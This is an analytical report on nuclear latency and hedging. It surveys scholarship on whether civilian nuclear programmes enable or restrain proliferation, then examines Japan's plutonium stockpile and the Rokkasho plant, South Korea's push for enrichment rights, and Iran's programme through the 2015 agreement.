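Among countries pursuing nuclear weapons, those with a nuclear energy programme faced American sanctions over the weapons in 29 percent of the years of pursuit, compared with 9 percent for those without one. The prospect of losing American supplies also influenced some governments. Sweden planned its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to obtain plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s it was using American heavy water, and in 1963 its officials decided that reactors running on American enriched uranium made more financial sense. The United States had kept this fuel cheap to encourage countries to choose it, and buyers had to accept inspections. Most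 Taiwanese officials at a 1977 meeting wanted to accept American demands because nuclear plants would soon provide half the island's electricity and the United States controlled the plants' fuel.

Miller chose Sweden, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as cases where restraint was plausible, and he concedes they are easy cases because all four were friendly with the United States. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa built bombs while they had energy programmes. The United States never threatened France with sanctions, and it waived those on India and Pakistan when other interests took priority. South African leaders expected sanctions to continue because of apartheid even if they gave up the bomb. The threat of sanctions works only if the supplier is willing to impose them and the buyer believes that compliance will end the pressure.

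Selection effects make all these comparisons harder to interpret, because suppliers and buyers don't choose at random. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann found that suppliers choose partners mainly for strategic reasons, favouring allies, enemies of their enemies, and democracies. An ally under a nuclear power's protection needs its own bomb less, so many such allies in the data would make civilian help look safer than it is. An enemy's enemy usually has a dangerous neighbour and so more reason to want a bomb, which would make the help look more harmful than it is. A government that already wants a bomb may also sign civilian agreements to get the training, in which case the ambition caused the cooperation.

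Miller measures reactors a year before weapons programmes, which removes only part of this last problem, since a government can plan a reactor and a bomb many years ahead. He also considers whether the United States and others kept power reactors out of the most worrying countries, which would make the remaining programmes look safe. He finds that they tried to in Libya and Iran, where weapons programmes had already begun, and succeeded only in Libya. But he cannot rule out unmeasured differences in motivation.

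The restraints may also be weakening. By 2017 American companies had won export orders for only 4 of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide. Miller thought the United States could use trade, aid and security commitments as leverage instead, though he did not consider this guaranteed. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, credits treaties and security commitments with much of the past success against proliferation but sees new reasons to doubt that it will continue.

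### Levite and Narang on hedging

Energy programmes often come with the ability to make bomb material, even if they rarely lead to bombs. Using Fuhrmann and Tkach's data on enrichment and reprocessing plants, Miller counts 21 countries that built such plants but never acquired nuclear weapons. Fifteen of the 21 had energy programmes. He argues that the threat of sanctions is a main reason many of them stopped at latency. He considers latency much less dangerous than a finished arsenal because latent states "cannot start nuclear wars".

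Ariel Levite, a former Israeli nuclear official, gave the standard account of why a government might stop there on purpose. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), he studied countries that had halted or reversed weapons programmes and found that many had kept the technical means to build a weapon within weeks to a few years, instead of fully renouncing the bomb. He called this hedging, and his definition also covers states that only appear to have the option. Hedging could therefore be a way to retreat from a weapons programme as well as to approach one.

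Vipin Narang's *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017) distinguishes three kinds of hedging from three ways of actively building a bomb.

| Strategy | What the government does |
| --- | --- |
| Technical hedging | Acquires civilian technology that would make a bomb possible, without preparing to build one |
| Insurance hedging | Shortens the path to a bomb in case a threat grows or an ally withdraws its protection |
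| Hard hedging | Puts many pieces of a weapons programme in place but holds back from the final decision |
| Sprinting | Builds a bomb quickly and openly, because it does not expect anyone to stop it |
| Sheltered pursuit | Builds a bomb while a major power protects it from pressure |
| Hiding | Builds a bomb in secret and hopes to reveal it only when it is finished |

A hard hedger can produce weapons-grade material and has done theoretical work on weapons and worked on ways to deliver them. Its mainstream politicians also openly debate whether to build a bomb. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* notes that hedging often reflects a lack of domestic consensus for going further. A technical hedger with the same enrichment plant could be years further from a weapon, but studies that count plants treat the two alike.

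### Volpe's middle level of latency

In *Atomic Leverage* (2017), Tristan Volpe examined whether a state can use latency to extract concessions. The state makes a demand and threatens to build a bomb if the other government refuses. The threat works only if the other government believes that refusing will probably lead to a bomb and that agreeing will probably prevent one. If it expects a bomb either way, it has no reason to agree.

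The most the other government should offer the state is L × (p − q), where L is the loss that government expects if the state gets a bomb, and p and q are the chances of a bomb if the state refuses and if it agrees. The figures below are invented to show how p − q can rise and then fall.

| Latency | Chance of a bomb after refusal (p) | Chance of a bomb after agreement (q) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
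| Low | 5% | 2% | 3 points |
| Middle | 60% | 15% | 45 points |
| High | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

A state's threat to build a bomb is hard to believe if it has little latency. A great deal of latency makes the threat easy to believe but undermines the state's promise not to build one, because it could take the concessions and still finish a bomb quickly. Volpe finds that a state is in the best bargaining position when it can produce fissile material but has not gone much further.

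North Korea's 1994 plutonium freeze resembles such a bargain, and its collapse over alleged secret enrichment illustrates why the promise is hard to trust. Volpe's argument also implies that a hedging government has a practical reason to accept inspections, because they can lower q without removing the plant that keeps p high.

Volpe writes mainly about making another government do something, which is usually harder than deterring it from acting. But he suggests that the same tension may affect deterrence. If an adversary expects a state to build a bomb anyway, the state's threat to build one if attacked gives the adversary little reason to hold back.

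### Whether latency deters attack

Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist who thought the spread of actual nuclear weapons could make wars less likely, called arsenals that exist only as a capability "at best a shaky deterrent". Michael Mazarr argued that a state could deter others simply by threatening to arm. Fuhrmann has since specified when he expects this to work. A state needs three things:

1. It can make fissile material.
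2. The stakes are high enough that its threat to build or use a bomb is believable.
3. Other governments believe that it is not already determined to build one.

*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* proposes three ways latency could deter an adversary. In "deterrence by proliferation", a state threatens to build nuclear weapons if another state acts against it. In "deterrence by delayed attack", it threatens to build them and then use them against the aggressor. "Deterrence by doubt" relies on the adversary's uncertainty about whether the state already has a bomb.

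The first two mechanisms work only if enough of the nuclear programme survives an attack. A state with one large plant could lose its deterrent in the first air raid. Spare centrifuges hidden in several places would be harder to destroy, but they would also look more like a secret weapons programme. Deterrence by doubt conflicts with the third condition more directly, because the state would have to reassure other governments that it is not building a bomb while leaving an adversary worried that it has one. Thorough inspections help reassure those governments but also make the adversary less worried.

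Fuhrmann and Tkach, in the 2015 article that introduced their count of plants, found that other states were less likely to target latent states in disputes. Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark were more pessimistic in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), arguing that latency brings more risk, including a greater likelihood of coercion and pressure to stop a country from getting a bomb.

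These findings conflict less directly than they seem to, because a latent state could face fewer border clashes and more sanctions at the same time. Whether latency makes it safer overall would then depend on how much harm each does. Air strikes on enrichment plants are also so rare that a study of all disputes could find a real average benefit and still provide little evidence about the danger to a particular state.

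States have attacked nuclear programmes often enough for researchers to study these attacks separately. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) finds that states are more likely to attack when they think the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways, and that they will accept serious consequences to do so. The introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* notes that a good number of the targeted programmes were officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards, so inspections do not guarantee protection.

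Selection is a problem here too, because many latent countries had powerful allies. Of the 15 latent countries with energy programmes in Miller's count, at least ten were allied with the United States or the Soviet Union for much of the Cold War, among them Belgium, Canada, Italy and Czechoslovakia. If few countries threatened Belgium, its NATO membership is a better explanation than its former reprocessing plant. A statistical model can include alliances, but there must still be enough unallied latent states to compare with the allied ones. The other five countries are Argentina, Brazil, Iran, Sweden and Yugoslavia, whose circumstances had little in common.

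A study can increase its number of observations by counting each country once a year, but observations of the same country, such as thirty years of Swedish policy, are not independent of each other. Earlier decades may also be a poor guide to later ones. Ford thinks latency gives states at least some deterrent, but that it probably mattered less when the superpowers had more than 60,000 nuclear weapons between them and could restrain their allies more easily. According to Miller, scholars have proposed more than thirty statistically significant predictors of proliferation, more than the number of countries that have pursued nuclear weapons since 1954.

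Case studies can reveal more about how latency works, because historians can look for evidence that leaders considered an adversary's ability to build a bomb before deciding what to do. A single well-documented case can show that latency sometimes deters or sometimes fails to, but it can't show how often. Failures are easier to identify because attacks are public, while a decision not to attack may leave no record. Iran, for example, was attacked in 2025 even though it arguably met all three of Fuhrmann's conditions.

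In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (August 2026), Fuhrmann returns to his argument from a year earlier that some countries can get part of the benefit of nuclear deterrence without building weapons. He still considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan particularly well placed to do so, because all three can make fissile material and few if any foreign observers think they are building a bomb. He also warns that the path for states seeking this leverage "can be rocky and uncertain".

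The countries he chose fit his theory, but it would be difficult to test there. All three are under American nuclear protection, so an adversary that leaves them alone may be deterred by American weapons rather than by the countries' own latency. The test would be clearer if that protection ended, but the three governments might then build weapons.

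## Japan's plutonium and South Korea's request for similar terms

Japan owns far more separated plutonium than any other non-nuclear-weapon state, and Fuhrmann uses it as an example of a country well placed to benefit from latency. Like Japan, South Korea has a large nuclear power industry and an alliance with the United States, but it has no stock of separated plutonium and no enrichment plant. It has been asking Washington for more freedom to enrich and reprocess.

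### The breeder plan and the dispute over Tokai

Japan has little fuel of its own, and its first long-term nuclear plan, in 1956, aimed at breeder reactors. The core of a breeder sits inside a blanket of uranium-238, which absorbs spare neutrons and turns into plutonium, so the reactor can make more fuel than it uses. Since uranium-238 makes up more than 99 percent of natural uranium, working breeders could extract dozens of times more energy from the same ore than ordinary reactors do. They would need reprocessing plants, first to extract plutonium from ordinary reactors' used fuel and later to recycle their own. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission still defends reprocessing on the grounds that Japan has few energy resources and that recycling reduces the volume and toxicity of nuclear waste.

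Japan built a pilot reprocessing plant at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo, to a French design. Most of the fuel it planned to reprocess there had come from the United States, and under a 1968 agreement the two governments first had to determine jointly that inspectors could safeguard the work effectively. The plant was almost ready to start when President Carter turned against commercial reprocessing in April 1977. His officials wanted Japan to modify it so that it would never produce pure plutonium. The Japanese replied that this would delay a finished plant for years, and resented that Western European countries could reprocess American fuel without asking permission.

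In September 1977 Japan and the United States agreed that Tokai could reprocess 99 tonnes of American-supplied fuel over two years, which could yield up to a tonne of plutonium. Japan postponed a plant for converting plutonium to oxide, and later adopted a method that mixes the plutonium with uranium before conversion. A bomb-maker would have to separate the two again, but could do so with ordinary chemistry. The United States repeatedly extended the permission while the two governments looked for a permanent arrangement.

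President Ronald Reagan's administration did not want to obstruct reprocessing in advanced countries that it trusted. Under an agreement with Japan in force since July 1988, the United States consents in advance to reprocessing at listed Japanese plants and to shipments of used fuel to Britain and France, so Japan doesn't have to request permission for each batch. The United States can suspend its consent if it sees a serious increase in the risk of proliferation or a threat to its own security. The first thirty-year term ended in 2018, and either country can now end the agreement on six months' notice.

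By the time Japan had this freedom, the breeder programme was running into trouble. Monju, the prototype, had a sodium leak and fire in 1995, ran for only about 250 days in all, and closed permanently in 2016. The smaller Joyo reactor has been idle since 2007, and its operator postponed the restart again in April 2026, according to Jiji Press' *JAEA Postpones Restart of Fast Reactor Joyo Again*. The Japan Times (2018) reported that Japan's atomic energy agency decided in 2014 to scrap the Tokai plant because it could not easily meet the safety rules that followed the Fukushima accident.

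Japanese power companies had meanwhile sent thousands of tonnes of used fuel to Europe, where reprocessing plants kept separating plutonium after Japan had lost its main use for it. The companies turned to mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium that some ordinary reactors can burn. They have used it slowly, partly because of local opposition and partly because Japan shut all its reactors after Fukushima and has restarted only some.

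### The stockpile at the end of 2025

Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). The next table divides the weights by the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg and gives the fissile share (plutonium-239 and plutonium-241 combined).

| Where the plutonium is | Amount | Significant quantities | Fissile share |
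| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 21.7 t | 2,710 | 66% |
| France | 12.8 t | 1,600 | 64% |
| Japan, reprocessing plants | 3.8 t | 470 | 65% |
| Japan, fuel fabrication plant | 3.9 t | 490 | 69% |
| Japan, reactors and laboratories | 2.2 t | 280 | 67% |
| Total | 44.4 t | 5,550 | 66% |

The 9.9 tonnes of plutonium inside Japan equal about 1,240 significant quantities. The amount in the country rose by 1.3 tonnes in 2025, when France delivered MOX fuel for two reactors at Takahama. Japan's total holdings at home and abroad did not change, because it neither separated any plutonium nor loaded any into a reactor that year. Another 201 tonnes remain in used fuel in Japan and cannot be used unless the fuel is reprocessed.

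Official figures show that Japan's plutonium stockpile is below weapons grade, although *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan's Nuclear Strategy* (2026), published by the Korea Economic Institute of America, describes it as "weapons-grade plutonium". Weapons-grade plutonium is at least 93 percent plutonium-239, but plutonium-239 and plutonium-241 together make up only 66 percent of Japan's stock. Most of the rest is plutonium-240, which is undesirable in weapons. Even the richest material the Cabinet Office lists separately, 113 kg at research facilities, is about 81 percent fissile. Japan once had some weapons-grade plutonium for reactor experiments, but in 2016 it sent this material to the United States in a 331 kg shipment of research plutonium.

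Japan's plutonium is reactor-grade, which makes it less convenient for weapons, though the US Department of Energy says such plutonium can be used in a bomb. The IAEA's conversion time of one to three weeks applies to such material whatever its grade, but it assumes preparations that Japan is not known to have made. According to the Korea Economic Institute, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, said Japan might need up to two years to make a plutonium weapon. He thought it could assemble a uranium weapon in six months to a year, though Japan has no large stock of weapons-grade uranium and would have to enrich it first.

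### The Rokkasho plant

Japan's stock of separated plutonium could soon grow again. In 1993 Japan Nuclear Fuel, which is owned mainly by the power companies, began building a much larger reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in the northern prefecture of Aomori, where it also runs an enrichment plant. The company expected to finish construction in 1997. The reprocessing plant separated several tonnes of plutonium in test runs between 2006 and 2008, but technical failures and later safety reviews have kept it out of commercial operation. Suzuki (2023), in *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga*, correctly predicted that the plant would also miss a 2024 target.

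Japan Nuclear Fuel has moved the plant's completion date 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The current date is the end of March 2027. In May 2026 Aomori's governor, Soichiro Miyashita, said the plant "will definitely be delayed" again, while the national government insisted that the date had not changed. By June the company had finished explaining its designs to the regulator but needed three to four months to prepare a revised application, according to its progress report, *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況* (2026). On 3 July an official of the national energy agency told Miyashita that completion might be delayed, and the governor asked for a schedule the company could keep, according to Saitama Shimbun's *青森知事「実現性高い新工程を」* (2026).

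If the company meets its plan, the plant will separate its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028 and reach 3.2 tonnes a year in the 2030 fiscal year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). A government projection, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *使用済燃料再処理等実施中期計画の変更について*, shows the national stock falling to 43.6 tonnes by March 2028 and rising to 45.0 tonnes a year later. Only four reactors can currently burn MOX fuel, and together they would use about 2.1 tonnes of plutonium a year. At that rate, the stock would grow by about 1.1 tonnes, or some 140 significant quantities, a year from 2030.

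In 2018 Japan's government promised to reduce its plutonium stockpile. In 2022 the power companies planned to burn about 6.6 tonnes a year by 2030, using MOX in twelve reactors, but they had burned an average of only about 0.35 tonnes a year between 2018 and the end of 2021. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (2023) notes that Japan had kept its stock from growing only because Rokkasho had not opened.

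### Whether Japan is hedging

Levite, who gave the standard account of hedging, treated Japan as its most prominent example. Documentary evidence from the late 1960s supports his view. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato declared in 1967 that Japan would not possess, produce or admit nuclear weapons. But from 1968 to 1970 he secretly explored whether Japan could and should develop the ability to make them (Kuramitsu 2026, *Revisiting Japan's Non-Nuclear Principles*). Scholars working for the cabinet's intelligence office concluded that Japan could produce a few plutonium bombs. They advised against it, because an arsenal would isolate Japan diplomatically and would not protect its crowded cities.

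A 1969 foreign ministry planning paper comes closer to a policy of hedging. It recommended that Japan do without nuclear weapons for the time being, but always keep the economic and technical potential to make them and let nobody interfere with it, whether or not Japan joined the NPT. This almost exactly fits the definition of "latency with intent". But the paper was internal, and historians have not shown that any cabinet made preserving this potential the purpose of the fuel cycle.

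Some politicians have since said that civilian plants provide a military option. In 2002 the opposition leader Ichiro Ozawa warned China that Japan could make thousands of warheads from the plutonium in its power stations. In 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, who became prime minister in 2024, said he did not think Japan needed nuclear weapons, but he wanted to keep its commercial reactors because they would let it make a warhead fairly quickly. He called this a tacit deterrent. These remarks show that prominent people value the option, though both men spoke decades after Japan chose its fuel cycle.

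The breeder plan is thirteen years older than the foreign ministry's paper, and many countries without nuclear weapons followed the same reasoning in the 1950s. The location of the plutonium is also hard to explain as a military choice. Almost four-fifths of it is in Britain and France, where Japan could not reach it in a crisis if those governments objected. A hedging government would have more use for a small stock of purer plutonium at home than for 44 tonnes of reactor-grade material spread over three countries. The breeder fits a military purpose better, because its uranium blanket yields plutonium of very high quality, but Monju hardly ran.

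Local politics is much of the reason Japan has continued reprocessing without the breeders. Aomori agreed to store used fuel at Rokkasho on the understanding that Japan Nuclear Fuel would reprocess it. Under a 1998 agreement, the company must arrange to send the fuel away if the project becomes seriously impracticable. Used fuel at Japan's reprocessing plants contains nearly 27 tonnes of plutonium, and the power stations that would have to take it back are short of storage space. If their pools filled up, they would eventually have to stop operating. According to The Nation (Thailand)'s *N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant in Northeastern Japan Shown to Press* (2025), Kansai Electric has also made promises about removing used fuel to Fukui, the prefecture where its reactors stand, and those promises depend on Rokkasho. Postponing the plant again is therefore easier to manage than cancelling it, which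 would cause an immediate dispute with both prefectures.

The industrial explanation better explains the size, quality and location of the stockpile. Hedging may still play a part, because a government can have several reasons to keep an expensive plant, and the military option may make some ministers less willing to close it. Narang classes Japan as an insurance hedger, which fits a country that wants to be able to respond if its ally withdraws. But the civilian nuclear industry would have given Japan most of its present latency even if nobody in the government had ever wanted a bomb.

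### Why most governments accept it

Japan's inspection record is the main reassurance about its plutonium. In June 2026 the IAEA again reached the broader conclusion, based on its 2025 inspections, that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. Japan's Cabinet Office also publishes more about the country's plutonium than international guidelines require, including measurement errors. In 2025 the material unaccounted for at Japan's two reprocessing plants was an apparent loss of 3.2 kg, less than half a significant quantity, but neither plant was separating plutonium that year.

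In 2003 Japan disclosed that its accounts for Tokai were short by 206 kg of plutonium, or about 26 significant quantities, after 25 years of operation. It later traced most of this to calculation errors and plutonium left in waste, but 59 kg remained unexplained. Inspectors found no sign of diversion. Matsukubo complains in *Reference Material* that the government has published less detail about individual facilities and processes since the release of the figures for the end of 2022. He expects the data to become harder to interpret if Rokkasho opens.

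The alliance with the United States also matters, because American nuclear weapons reduce Japan's need for its own and American consent to reprocessing gives Washington some control. China and South Korea have been more wary of Japan's nuclear debates, so acceptance comes mostly from Japan's allies and trading partners.

Public opinion and Sato's three principles are the main domestic restraints. Parliament adopted the principles as a resolution in 1971 but never made them law. They forbid weapons but not the material for making them, so they do not limit the plutonium stock. In an August 2025 survey, 69 percent of respondents agreed with upholding the principles. In a Nikkei poll that December, 46 percent favored upholding them and 39 percent favored a review.

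The present debate is mostly about the third principle, which keeps other countries' nuclear weapons out. Japan has never applied it strictly. In 1960 Japan and the United States secretly agreed that American ships carrying nuclear weapons could pass through without prior consultation, and in 1969 Sato and President Richard Nixon secretly agreed that the United States could bring nuclear weapons back to Okinawa in an emergency. In 2010 the foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, said publicly that a future government might have to allow a temporary port call if Japan's security depended on it.

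Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wrote in 2024 that excluding American nuclear weapons from Japan is unrealistic when the country relies on them for protection. In November 2025 she called the three non-nuclear principles a policy guideline "at this stage" and would not say whether they would remain in Japan's revised security strategy. Survivors of the atomic bombings protested, and her ministers said the government still upheld the principles. Takaichi's landslide election victory in February 2026 gave her more room to change the policy, though her party was divided over it. Kuramitsu links the timing to a new American submarine-launched nuclear missile, due around 2034, which could bring nuclear weapons back into Japanese ports.

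Dropping the third principle would not bring Japan closer to building its own bomb. Kuramitsu suggests it could even weaken the case for building one by making American protection more credible. She also warns that neighbouring countries might see any revision as a departure from Japan's pacifist tradition.

### South Korea's weapons programme and its American agreement

South Korea's nuclear history was less reassuring than Japan's. President Park Chung-hee authorised secret work on nuclear weapons in the early 1970s, after the United States had withdrawn about 20,000 soldiers from the country. His government sought a reprocessing plant from France and a heavy-water research reactor from Canada, of the same general type as the one that supplied India's plutonium. In 1975 South Korea ratified the NPT, but Park told American journalists that it would build nuclear weapons if it lost American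 protection. The weapons effort faded in the years after his government gave up the French plant.

In 1992 the two Koreas agreed not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants. North Korea has since built both, while South Korea has kept to the agreement. But in 2004 South Korea admitted that scientists had conducted experiments without telling the IAEA. They had separated a fraction of a gram of plutonium in 1982 and used lasers to enrich tiny amounts of uranium in 2000, in one case to 77 percent. The quantities had no military value, and the agency found no evidence that the work had continued. Public opinion in South Korea is also very different from Japan's. In recent surveys by the Asan Institute, a research organisation in Seoul, more than 70 percent of South Koreans have favoured their country having its own nuclear weapons.

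Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea* reports that South Korea needs American consent to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel covered by its current agreement with the United States. Reuters' *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks* describes the terms slightly differently, reporting that the agreement does not allow South Korea to reprocess used fuel or to enrich uranium for military purposes. The first account is closer to the text of the 2015 agreement, which created a joint commission that can consider enrichment below 20 percent. The agreement also allows research on some early steps in recycling used fuel. South Korea therefore has a way to request the consent that Japan already has.

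South Korea's civilian argument is similar to Japan's. It imports its reactor fuel, and its power stations are running out of room for used fuel. Reprocessing would solve the storage problem only slowly, since it leaves highly radioactive waste that also needs a permanent site. An enrichment plant would make the fuel supply more secure, especially while countries are trying to buy less fuel from Russia.

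### The negotiations of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Washington said it supported a process that could lead to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, and it approved the construction of South Korean nuclear-powered attack submarines. In February 2026 South Korea's foreign minister and the American energy secretary agreed to start working-level consultations, according to KBS World's *سيول وواشنطن تتفقان على إحراز تقدم ملموس في التعاون النووي والغواصات*. The first formal talks took place on 2 and 3 June.

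South Korea's foreign ministry said that it wanted enrichment and reprocessing "purely for civilian and commercial purposes", and that the submarines would need a separate agreement because their use of nuclear energy is military. The separation matters because the standard safeguards agreement lets a state arrange to withdraw material from inspection for a non-explosive military use such as submarine propulsion. The defence minister has said that the submarines will use low-enriched uranium, so a domestic enrichment plant could supply both programmes unless the agreement forbade it. The plant's centrifuges would give South Korea the same latency whichever programme it was built for.

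Yu (2026), in *난항 겪는 '한·미 원자력 협상'...신뢰 회복이 관건*, reported in July that working negotiations between South Korea and the United States had fallen well behind expectations. That month's American agreement with Saudi Arabia gave Seoul a new argument, and South Korea wants the same right to enrich uranium, according to Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : Séoul veut le même droit d'enrichir l'uranium que l'Arabie saoudite*. South Korea has the stronger case because it has an Additional Protocol and a large fleet of reactors, and Saudi Arabia has neither. An American official at a briefing in Seoul saw opportunities to cooperate on enrichment and reprocessing but said that many issues remained, Korea JoongAng Daily reported.

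Giving South Korea the advance consent that Japan has would go much further than the Saudi terms, which so far promise only a study, and would make it harder to refuse the next ally that asked. For the United States, a jointly owned or sealed enrichment plant would be a less risky concession than reprocessing, because it would not leave South Korea with a stock of separated plutonium.

### How the Iran wars entered both debates

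The Korea Economic Institute, which is registered in Washington as an agent of a South Korean public corporation, published its analysis two weeks after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. It argued that latency had failed to protect Iran and might also fail Japan and South Korea, because both could be close enough to a bomb to alarm their neighbours but not to deter them. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment described Iran as near enough to a weapon to justify an attack but unwilling to take the step that might have prevented one.

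The comparison with Iran is weaker for Japan today. Japan has had tonnes of separated plutonium for decades and no one has attacked its plants, and a country that bombed Rokkasho would risk war with the United States. Few foreign governments think Japan is building a bomb, which meets one of Fuhrmann's conditions for latent deterrence. The comparison becomes stronger if Japan or South Korea decides to arm. Analysts call the time between a visible decision and a usable arsenal the "window of vulnerability". South Korea's would be longer than Japan's, since Hecker thinks South Korea would need more than two years just to produce the fissile material. However, Panda suspects it is further along than Japan in the research needed for a warhead.

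If either government entered that window, it would probably be because it no longer trusted American protection. Without that protection, China, Russia or North Korea would have less reason to hold back. Panda expects China and Russia to begin with cyberattacks and other measures short of force. The MIT political scientist Richard Samuels says the people Tokyo and Seoul would have to convince are the Chinese and the Russians.

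Other experts quoted in the analysis are more concerned about the alliance than about Iran. Noboru Yamaguchi, a retired Japanese general who advises the government, says he no longer believes in any kind of deterrence. Hecker points out that if Washington stopped punishing allies for moving towards a bomb, they would face far fewer consequences for doing so. These are individual judgements and do not show that the wars have changed policy in Tokyo or Seoul. South Korea had been asking for looser terms long before the first attack on Iran in June 2025.

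## Iran's nuclear programme inside the treaty from 2002 to 2026

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970, and nobody has shown that it ever built a nuclear weapon. It has the same formal status as Japan, but it hid part of its programme from inspectors for 18 years, has no ally to protect it as the United States protects Japan, and has been hostile to Washington and Israel since its 1979 revolution. Foreign governments have responded to its enrichment plants with sanctions, sabotage, negotiated limits and two wars.

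### Natanz and the weapons work before 2003

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. Natanz turned out to be a large underground enrichment plant, and its centrifuges were based on designs bought through A. Q. Khan's network. At Arak, Iran was building a plant to make heavy water for a reactor well suited to producing plutonium.

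Keeping the Natanz plant secret was not clearly a breach, because Iran's arrangement with the IAEA at the time required it to submit the design of a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material entered, and no material had yet entered. Iran did breach its safeguards agreement by failing to declare nuclear material. During 2003 inspectors established that it had imported uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it, had used some of it to test centrifuges at a workshop in Tehran, and had separated a little plutonium. The amounts were too small for a bomb, but a safeguards agreement obliges a state to declare even such small amounts.

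Iran also had a military project, later known as the Amad Plan, in which engineers worked on explosives, detonators and ways to fit a warhead to a missile. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted this work in the autumn of 2003. The IAEA reported in 2015 that some activities had continued after 2003, but that it had no credible indications of any after 2009. It also found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some technical skills. Iran denies that it ever had a weapons programme and cites a religious ruling against nuclear weapons by Ali Khamenei, supreme leader until 2026.

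In *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst who worked on Iran, attributes the halt to Iran's weapons project to international pressure and the risk of attack. He dates Iran's hedging from the halt, because Iran kept improving its enrichment without pursuing a dedicated weapons project. Stopping warhead work reduced Iran's latency only a little, because that work takes less time than enrichment. Warhead work is also much harder to reconcile with Article II than enrichment is.

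### The demand to suspend enrichment and Iran's reply

Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran in October 2003 to suspend enrichment and to apply an Additional Protocol. The arrangement broke down in August 2005, when Iran resumed converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. On 24 September 2005 the IAEA's board found, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, that Iran's earlier concealment amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, and Iran stopped applying the protocol.

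In July 2006 the council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, and it imposed four rounds of sanctions between that December and June 2010. Iran instead expanded from one experimental chain of 164 centrifuges running in spring 2006 to about 19,000 centrifuges installed by 2013. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed another secret plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, which Iran had disclosed to the IAEA only days before. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. That many could have made only a few percent of one large reactor's annual fuel, but they could have turned reactor-grade uranium into enough material for a bomb in about six months.

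Iran argued throughout that Article IV gives every party a right to the fuel cycle. Iranian diplomats said the demand that Iran stop enriching uranium was discriminatory, because Japan, Germany and Brazil also enrich and no one demanded that they stop. They argued that Iran had corrected its reporting failures and that the Security Council could not legitimately take away an "inalienable" right. They also said that Iran could not depend on foreign fuel, citing its experience with the French-led enrichment company Eurodif.

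Western governments replied that the right covers only peaceful purposes, and that a government with Iran's record of concealment had to restore confidence before others could accept that its purpose was peaceful. They also pointed out that the council had asked for a suspension of enrichment, not a permanent ban. Under the UN Charter, a member's duty to carry out the council's binding decisions overrides its rights under other treaties.

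The Security Council's demand was binding, which settles most of the legal dispute from July 2006 onwards. Under the treaty alone, Iran's position is stronger than its opponents tend to admit, but the warhead studies are the best evidence against its claim to a peaceful purpose. The economic case for enrichment is also weak, because Iran has only one working power reactor, at Bushehr, and Russia supplies the fuel. That fuel is enriched to 4.5 percent, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

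### The limits of the 2015 agreement

In July 2015 Iran accepted temporary limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The agreement, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The table compares its main limits with the situation just before the first attacks, by which time the agreement had largely collapsed.

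| Subject | Limit in the agreement | Duration | Situation by June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent | 15 years | Up to 60 percent |
| Stock of enriched uranium | About 203 kg (300 kg as a gas compound) | 15 years | About 9,900 kg |
| Enrichment at Natanz | 5,060 first-generation centrifuges | 10 years | Well over 10,000 centrifuges, many of them advanced |
| Fordow | No enrichment | 15 years | Enriching to 60 percent |
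| Plutonium | Arak reactor redesigned to make little of it, no reprocessing | 15 years | Reactor unfinished, no known reprocessing |
| Supply chain | Monitoring of centrifuge manufacture and uranium ore | 20 and 25 years | Monitoring ended |

The negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from the two or three months that American officials estimated before the agreement. The whole permitted stock contained about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of the IAEA's significant quantity. At a little under 1 SWU per machine per year, 5,060 centrifuges would have taken about a year to do the remaining enrichment. In that time they could have produced only about a twentieth of the fuel for one large reactor. A plant small enough to give a year's warning was therefore commercially useless, and Iran mainly kept its expertise, its option and its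 claim to a right to enrich.

The agreement did not settle the dispute over Article IV. It allowed Iran to enrich uranium without saying that the NPT entitled it to, and it stated that its terms set no precedent for other countries. The Security Council ended its earlier resolutions, including the demand that Iran suspend enrichment. It also created a procedure, called snapback, that let a single party to the agreement restore all of those resolutions without facing a veto.

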